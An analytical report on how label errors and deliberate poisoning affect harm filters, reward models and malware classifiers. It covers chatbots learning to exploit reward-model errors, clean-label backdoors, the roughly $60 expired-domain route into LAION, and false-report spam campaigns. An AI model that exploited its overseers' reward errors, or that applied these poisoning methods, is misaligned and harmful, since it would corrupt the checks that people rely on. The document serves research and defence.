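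Auditing a dataset by relabelling it can reveal some of the labellers' errors, as in Ferrao and colleagues' study of WildGuardMix. But the audit finds only the errors that the auditors recognise. If labellers wrongly marked 100 harmful requests as safe and half of those would also fool the auditors, the audit finds about 50 errors. It therefore underestimates the error rate, and the errors it misses are those most likely to fool a reviewer again.

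### Why optimisation finds the errors in a reward

A reward model's mistakes matter more when developers train another system to get high scores from it. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad but convincing answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that answer above all the others. If the reward model scores the rest correctly, its error rate is 0.1%. The developer then improves the chatbot by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

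| Number of answers generated | Chance of keeping a bad but convincing answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

Every row uses the same reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers has the same effect as an attacker trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, even though nobody set out to deceive the reward model. Reinforcement learning does something similar by making high-scoring answers more likely at each step.

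Developers can limit this by penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty, the KL divergence, measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. If $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $\hat r(y)$ is its score and $c$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

$$p(y)\ \propto\ p_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/c}.$$

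Suppose the bad answer scores two points more than the others, which all score the same. With a penalty strength of 1, its probability rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. With a strength of 0.2, it rises to 96%. A strong penalty therefore limits rare errors. But if 10% of the original answers were bad in this way, they would rise to 45% even with a strength of 1. The penalty also limits real improvements, because a rare answer that deserves its high score becomes more likely by the same factor.

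### Whether vulnerable helper models can be contained

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that such errors threaten many plans for making advanced AI safe. Most of these plans use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check a more powerful main model. If training rewards the main model for high scores from a helper with exploitable errors, the main model can learn to exploit those errors instead of doing the task well.

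The essay's main evidence that capable systems remain exploitable comes from the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. They trained it with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it won 97% of its games against one superhuman version. FAR.AI concedes that results in Go may not hold elsewhere. In 2023 it gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers would solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transformed society, and a 35% chance that they would never solve it.

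The risk is highest when the helper's scores directly train the main model. It is lower when the helper only inspects the finished model, although some of the risk returns if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes. FAR.AI therefore suggests limiting how strongly training optimises the main model against the helper's scores. One option is to start from a model that imitates people and add a limited amount of optimisation. For example, if a developer keeps the best of $n$ answers, no answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as before.

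A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that ordinary RLHF can already contain the problem, because the reward model only has to be accurate for answers that the chatbot currently gives. When the chatbot starts to exploit an error in the reward model, people rate some of the resulting answers, and the new ratings correct the reward model. A KL penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much in the meantime. On this view, a vulnerable reward model mainly increases the number of human ratings required.

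One of the essay's authors partly agreed but thought that the number of ratings could become impractical, especially when developers train a model to do things that no human can. The author also worried that even temporarily rewarding bad behaviour could teach the model something that later training would hide instead of removing. The author therefore also suggested returning the chatbot to an earlier version whenever people corrected the reward model, so that the chatbot would not keep what it had learned from the faulty rewards.

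The commenter acknowledged that the argument only works if raters resist deception. Repeated ratings will eventually correct the reward model if raters approve 30% of some kind of bad answer, but will confirm its mistake if they approve 65%, as in one of Wen and colleagues' tests. Limiting optimisation still helps in the second case, because the chatbot will give such answers less often.

### When a stronger model learns from a weaker labeller

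In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from the labels of a less capable person or model. The stronger model sometimes becomes more accurate than its labeller, because it has already learned something about the task and may not reproduce every error. Whether it corrects the errors depends on whether it can detect the inputs that the labeller gets wrong.

Suppose a labeller checks 5,000 harmful messages, 1,000 of which share a disguise. The labeller misses 10% of the 4,000 plain messages and 60% of the disguised ones, making 1,000 errors in total. The table compares three models that learn the majority label for each kind of message they can distinguish.

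| | Plain messages missed | Disguised messages missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Model that cannot recognise the disguise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that recognises the disguise | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same model, if the labeller misses 40% of disguised messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that can't recognise the disguise learns to flag all harmful messages, because 80% of them are labelled "harmful". A model that can recognise it learns to treat disguised messages as safe, because most of them are labelled "safe". This second model makes as many errors in total as its labeller, but all of them are on disguised messages, including the 400 that the labeller caught. Greater ability can therefore make a model better at copying its labeller's systematic errors.

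The stronger model's earlier training may counteract this by acting like extra correct labels, as in the earlier formula for pretrained models. In the example, the model would flag the disguised messages if its earlier knowledge was worth more than 200 correct labels. If the labeller missed all 1,000 messages, that knowledge would need to be worth more than 1,000 correct labels. Developers can also train for a shorter time or give more weight to the model's own predictions, but both can entrench the model's existing mistakes.

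### Which second opinions are independent

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the general problem of systematic human error. It assumes that the model knows more about its task than the people who rate its outputs, and that these raters may not immediately see an output's true quality. The institute asks how developers can design the rating process so that the model still learns to produce good outputs.

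One of its suggestions is to give confident ratings more weight. This helps if people are less sure when they are wrong. But when Wen and colleagues had reviewers check a model's answers to reading questions, the reviewers approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. Weighting by confidence would have increased the influence of those errors. Discussion between raters can spread a correct objection from one rater to the rest, but it can also spread a mistake, and the ratings are no longer independent afterwards.

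A second labeller is most useful if the inputs that fool the first don't fool it. The Go experiments give some idea of how much changing systems can help. The opponent that usually beat KataGo won only about 3% of its games against two other strong programs when used unchanged. But a human player on the team adapted its strategy and could then often beat one of those programs. A second labeller may therefore stop a disguise that a sender developed against the first, until the sender can practise against the second.

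Language models and people may also differ in what they find convincing. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared a language-model judge with two human raters on 180 claims and found a correlation of 0.22 between the judge's trust scores and the average human rating. This low correlation does not show that the judge and the raters make independent errors, because the two raters also used the rating scale differently. The test also measured how trustworthy the claims seemed, not whether they were true.

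Having a person check inputs with help from an AI model can remove some of this independence. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), 300 people considered an AI judge's verdicts together with its reasoning, and a majority agreed with the judge in every case. The paper warns that the reasoning probably influenced them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the judge was right.

Help that includes opposing arguments may be safer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. Five groups of 25 people each received a different kind of explanation. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy and the share of correct answers accepted.

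| What people received with the answer | Accuracy of their judgements | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The results also give little reason to withhold all explanation, because people who saw only the answer had the lowest accuracy, and the answers they accepted were the most likely to be wrong.

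The UK institute also proposes letting one copy of a model criticise another in front of a human judge. It notes that in earlier experiments with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

Expert review helps most when experts have information that the first labeller lacked. A fraud investigator, for example, might check whether an invoice came from a real supplier instead of judging how genuine it looks. An expert who sees only the same text and has little time may make the same mistake as the first labeller. The UK institute adds that reviewers who see almost only harmless cases may struggle to stay attentive enough to catch the rare harmful one.

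Information about what happened afterwards can be even more independent, because the wording of a request can't change it. This feedback made a large difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but it is not always available. A company may learn from a victim that a message it had allowed through was fraudulent, but may never find out what someone did with a chatbot's answer.

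## How realistic deliberate mislabelling is

A harmful input disguised well enough to fool an honest labeller can end up in a training set labelled as safe without any tampering. Planting such labels on purpose takes much more preparation.

### What an attacker has to control

The attacker must get harmful, marked inputs into the training data with the label "safe". Enough of these examples must survive the developer's cleaning, and the developer must train a model on the remaining data. The attacker must then be able to send marked inputs to that model. This extra requirement distinguishes backdoors in Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy for NIST.

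The table compares five ways into a training set. The ratings are rough judgements, because companies differ in how they collect and check data.

| Route | Placing inputs | Influencing labels | Surviving cleaning | Reaching a model | Using the exception later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Easy, anyone can send a message | Direct | Harder if the company limits each user's influence | Likely if the company trains on reports | Easy |
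| Crowd labelling | Hard, the company usually chooses the inputs | Direct, but only on assigned items | Hard if several people label each item | Likely | Easy if the product is public |
| Shared malware feeds | Easy, anyone can submit a file | Indirect, through antivirus programs | Uncertain, there are too many files to check by hand | Likely, but the attacker may not know whose | Easy |
| Public web data | Possible for part of the data | Usually indirect | Uncertain, filters vary | Likely for popular datasets | Depends on the product |
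| Insider access | Easy | Direct | Easier, an insider may know the checks | Very likely | Easy if the product is public |

Voting limits what a few dishonest workers can do in crowd labelling, which looks like the obvious target. Suppose three workers label each message, the majority decides, and honest workers always recognise the harm. An attacker who controls 10% of the workers wins the vote on only 2.8% of marked messages, or one or two out of 50. This rises to 50% if the attacker controls half the workers, and to 90% if they control 80%.

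An insider faces fewer obstacles, especially during fine-tuning, where the training set is often small. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a laboratory demonstration in which a poisoned language model misclassified security alerts. The demonstration shows what someone with access to the training data could do, but not how often people misuse that access.

### Attempts on record

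The clearest account of attackers labelling harmful messages as safe comes from Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein led anti-abuse research at Google, so this is a first-hand report, although nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. He describes the campaigns as attempts and does not say whether any changed the filter. He also does not say that the emails shared a mark, so the spammers may have wanted to make the filter more lenient in general, which he calls model skewing, rather than plant a narrow exception.

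Bursztein recommends that a company limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply, compare each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and release it only if it passes a curated test set of attacks and normal messages. These defences suit mass campaigns better than small backdoors. If a few hundred false reports are enough to create a backdoor, an attacker can stay below a limit on each user, and the comparison and curated test will miss the backdoor unless they include marked messages.

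Such campaigns may have become more common as filters came to depend on user feedback. In 2008, researchers showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless by causing it to block legitimate email. In *interesting paper*, a message to the filter's mailing list, Mason (2008) replied that he had not seen spammers using a very similar attack that was already known. But one developer's impression and one company's report are too little evidence to establish a trend.

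Disputes over shared malware feeds concern the opposite error, harmless files labelled as malicious. In iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a 2015 Reuters story, two former employees alleged that the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab spent years tricking competitors' antivirus programs into flagging harmless files. SecurityWeek gives the alleged peak as 2009 to 2013. The former employees said Kaspersky engineers altered common files to look infected and uploaded them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus programs and shares the results.

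Kaspersky denied the allegations. It told Reuters, in a reply that Entrepreneur also published, that it had been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party caused it to misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* adds that AVG and Microsoft had earlier noticed a campaign to create false detections but never named a culprit.

Other evidence shows that the method could work. The chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly copied rivals' detections. In an experiment that Kaspersky publicised in 2010, a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. False labels therefore probably did spread through shared feeds. Several companies say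 that someone spread them deliberately, but who did it remains disputed. The reports also concern antivirus products in general, which may copy a detection without training a model on it.

Public catalogues of attacks on AI systems include another VirusTotal case. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had produced many altered versions of one ransomware file. Some versions would not run but still received the ransomware family's label. The original catalogue entry, which survives in a copy at Hack Liberty, adds that several vendors adopted the label and that this poisoned their models. It names the McAfee team as the reporter but gives "None" as its source. The evidence for the odd files and their labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for any effect on a trained model.

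### Incidents that did not involve labels

Security companies and researchers sometimes call demonstrations on real products "real-world" and changes to data that no model trains on "poisoning". Counting such cases as attacks on labels would make deliberate mislabelling look better documented than it is.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) lists several real-world incidents of "retrieval poisoning". In one, the security company Zenity Labs showed that a single document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers. In another, Noma Security showed that a shared document could make Google's AI search leak private emails. In both cases, the people who placed the documents were testing the products. The systems read the documents while answering a question, so the documents changed the model's input, not its training data or labels.

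The security vendor Trend Micro says that a case study it submitted to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" against a model hosted in the cloud. The company was describing its own discovery, in connection with 1,453 AI models it had found in online registries. An intruder who can reach a stored model may be able to alter or replace it without changing any training labels, so this is weak evidence that anyone has planted false labels.

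*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed allegedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, and found similar problems. Academics had carried out some of the attacks on realistic or live systems without malice, so it was unclear who would want to do the same for gain. Other attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

### What it costs to alter public web data

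Web-scale datasets are too large to check by hand. Some are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker already had access to the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get chosen material into web-scale datasets.

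Some of the listed addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, would cost at most $60 a year. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.01% and 0.6% of each dataset they studied.

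The attacker in this study knew the published list but had no inside knowledge, no help from the people who maintained the dataset and no control over the captions. The attacker could still make a caption wrong by replacing the image. If the caption is "dog" and the address now returns a picture of a cat, the example is mislabelled. An attacker who can change inputs but not labels can look for examples that already have the label they want and replace their inputs.

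To test the effect, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M. Altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, changed a model's classification of one chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both tests targeted a single image instead of planting a mark, and the second caused a false alarm rather than making a harmful image pass as safe.

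Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested images from them, without altering any public data. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks. In one older dataset, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found a single suspicious one, which belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either.

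That search could easily have missed an attack. By 2022, about 180 million images in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset's release, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of the domains involved. Their result makes a large, crude attack on those datasets unlikely, but 1,000 altered images would be hard to find among so many ordinary changes.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes periodic copies that developers use for training. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a copy made before then preserves it. The researchers estimated that a well-prepared attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles in a copy, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They expected account bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia articles aren't labelled as harmful or safe, so this attack threatens a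 language model's general training more than a harm filter.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, so users can reject altered files. This check also rejects images with harmless edits, because those change the code too. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but a developer who required a match could have used only 1.1 million of them.

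The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls poisoning of web-scale data "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". This fairly describes an attacker's access to the data, but a particular developer's filters might remove the altered examples, or that developer might not use the dataset.

### Malware classifiers and labels the attacker cannot set

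Security companies train malware classifiers on files from shared feeds, which take their labels from a pool of antivirus programs. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) assumed that an attacker could not control those labels. Their attacker uses clean-label poisoning. The attacker submits harmless files that carry a mark, the antivirus programs correctly label them as harmless, and the attacker later adds the same mark to malware.

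They tested the idea on a public training set of 600,000 Windows files, each described by 2,351 features. The table shows results for a classifier based on decision trees. The last column covers malware that a clean classifier had caught, and gives the share that passed once it carried the mark.

| What the attacker knew and could change | Marked share of training files | Malware that passed |
|---|---|---|
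| Knew the model and the data, could change any feature | 1% | More than 97% |
| Did not know the model and practised on a substitute | 1% | About 82% |
| Could change only 17 features, saw only the model's answers | 1% | About 55% |
| Could change only 17 features, had a substitute model and a fifth of the data | 1% | About 11% |
| The same | 4% | About 40% |

The 17 features are those that the researchers' tool could change in a Windows program without breaking it. The attack was much weaker when the attacker could change only these features and had little knowledge, so 97% is a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could achieve. Even 11% could be useful to someone who releases malware in bulk. In the strongest version of the attack, accuracy on unmarked files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, too little for a routine test to raise concern.

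It is harder to judge how many files an attacker would need. One per cent of this training set is 6,000 files, but Severi and colleagues say that companies need tens to hundreds of millions of files for training. At 100 million, 1% would be a million files. If the number of marked examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, 6,000 might still be enough. Severi and colleagues' results do not show which matters more for malware.

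Attacks designed for images often cannot be applied to programs. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) points out that a change to a program's features may be impossible to make in a working file. It also assumes that the attacker cannot control labels. Its attack aims for an exception that covers only selected malware, which defenders are less likely to notice.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, question the assumption that attackers can't control the labels. They added small, inactive pieces of known malware to harmless Android apps. On average, 20 antivirus programs then flagged each app, enough for many researchers to count it as malicious. This let them choose the label without access to the labelling system.

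False labels on 1% of a training set of 40,000 apps reduced the performance of malware detectors by 15% when developers required few false alarms. Six mislabelled apps, or 0.015%, could make a detector flag one particular harmless app. Common tools for extracting an app's features did not extract the pieces added to the apps, so the classifier was trained on apparently ordinary apps labelled "malicious".

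A false "harmless" label is harder to get than a false "malicious" one. To make an app look malicious, an attacker only has to add something that antivirus programs recognise, but to make malware look harmless, the attacker has to hide it from nearly all of them. Many datasets also take their harmless apps from the Google Play store, which checks them first. An attacker who can already get malware past those checks has less reason to poison a classifier, although the exception that the classifier learns might still work after antivirus programs can recognise the original malware.

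### What practitioners say about access

Whether attacks like these could work in practice depends partly on how many companies give outsiders access to their data. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), and 201 of them answered every question.

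Only 6.6% of the participants (about 18 people) said that third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said that third parties could not. A backdoor attacker also needs to submit inputs later, and 4.7% (about 13 people) said that third parties had both kinds of access. These figures exclude employees and clients, so they don't measure the risk from insiders.

Outsiders who cannot reach training data directly may still be able to reach its sources. Among participants who said that their training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% took at least half of their data from public sources. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned someone else's models. A backdoor in such a model could affect a company even if its own data was clean.

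Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions in research. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the participants took that share of their data from public sources, and about 30% used no public data. The comparison probably makes the papers' assumptions look more realistic than they are, because an attacker can rarely alter everything a company takes from the web; $60 bought Carlini and colleagues control of only 0.01% of a dataset.

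*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still marked 5%, 10% and 20% of images and reassigned their labels at will. Such experiments are a simple way to study how a model learns an exception, but they don't show that anyone could arrange the data this way in practice. Many papers use unrealistic rates, but poisoning can still be realistic because a small number of examples can be enough whatever their share of the data, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) also points out.

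The survey gives only a rough picture of the industry. The researchers recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and more than three quarters of them worked for companies based in North America or Europe. A fifth of the participants did not answer the question about public data. The answers also predate the rapid spread of chatbots and AI agents in business since 2023.

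### Whether attackers would bother

Sceptics argue that attackers have easier options. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers defeat machine learning with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given little priority to the elaborate attacks that researchers study. Many of those attacks require gradients, which are mathematical information about a model.

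Apruzzese and colleagues take part of their evidence from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. When the researchers looked for the causes, they found that most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the others used tricks that had been familiar for decades. The pages show how phishers try to get past a trained model, but examining them would not reveal whether someone had tampered with its training.

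Cost is central to their argument. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars. Researchers more often counted how many times an attacker had to query the model. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winners needed 320 queries, while the third-placed team needed 608 but submitted its solution first. If time matters more than queries, the third-placed team may have had the cheaper attack.

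Bursztein's account supports the view that evasion is easy. He describes underground services that test malicious files against every antivirus program, and others that disguise files and guarantee they will go undetected. A criminal can buy these services without altering anyone's training data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise argues that simple changes can evade systems that detect network intrusions, even if the attacker knows nothing about the model.

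Poisoning can still be worthwhile if the attacker reuses the exception often enough. Severi and colleagues note that poisoning takes more effort at the start but can then work for many pieces of malware. Suppose planting an exception costs $10,000 and works one time in five, and each marked message saves 10 cents compared with disguising messages individually. The expected saving is 2 cents per message, so the attacker breaks even after 500,000 messages. A bulk spammer might send that many quickly, but someone who wants a single harmful answer from a chatbot would do better to keep rewording the request.

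Heavy use also makes an exception easier to find, because victims complain and the harmful messages that got through all carry the same mark. The developer can then retrain the filter, and the attacker loses the investment. Poisoning therefore seems most attractive to someone who sends a lot of material before anyone reacts, or who needs only a few highly valuable successes.

A common reply to the sceptics is that successful poisoning may go unnoticed, since a message that a backdoor lets through looks like any other mistake. Carlini and colleagues thought it plausible that someone had already used their attack because it was so easy, although they found no evidence of this. The possibility of unnoticed attacks is a reason to treat a lack of reports cautiously, but it is not evidence that attacks have happened or are common.

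Apruzzese and colleagues are also cautious about their own claim. They found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, but they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their argument is stronger against complicated methods than against false reports, which need no gradients. Reporting spam as "not spam" is the sort of simple tactic they expect from real attackers.

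### Why the frequency is unknown

A public case is the end of a long chain. Someone has to attempt an attack, the company has to notice it, and somebody then has to disclose it. If $A$ is the number of attempts, $d$ the share that companies notice and $r$ the share of those that become public, the number of public cases is about

$$A \times d \times r.$$

Suppose there are five public cases. If companies notice half of all attempts ($d$ = 50%) and half of those become public ($r$ = 50%), there were about 20 attempts. If they notice 5% and 10% of those become public, there were about 1,000. Nobody has measured $d$ or $r$, so five public cases are consistent with either total. The public cases are probably also unrepresentative, since a large number of false reports is easier to notice than 50 carefully chosen ones.

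Even when a company finds wrong labels, it may not know whether anyone planted them. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from false malware detections was hard to assess because antivirus programs produce them for many reasons and companies catch many incidents before they affect more than a few customers. A harmful message may likewise be labelled "safe" because of an attacker, a deceived labeller or a mistake.

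Surveys alone cannot fill this gap, because respondents can report only the attacks they noticed. A useful estimate would need to start with how many companies train on labels from outsiders and how many such labels they accept. Companies would also have to publish how many suspicious reports they reject, and have independent experts recheck random samples of the labels they keep. If those experts found a group of similar mistakes, the company could check which accounts supplied the labels and whether those accounts later sent messages with the same mark.
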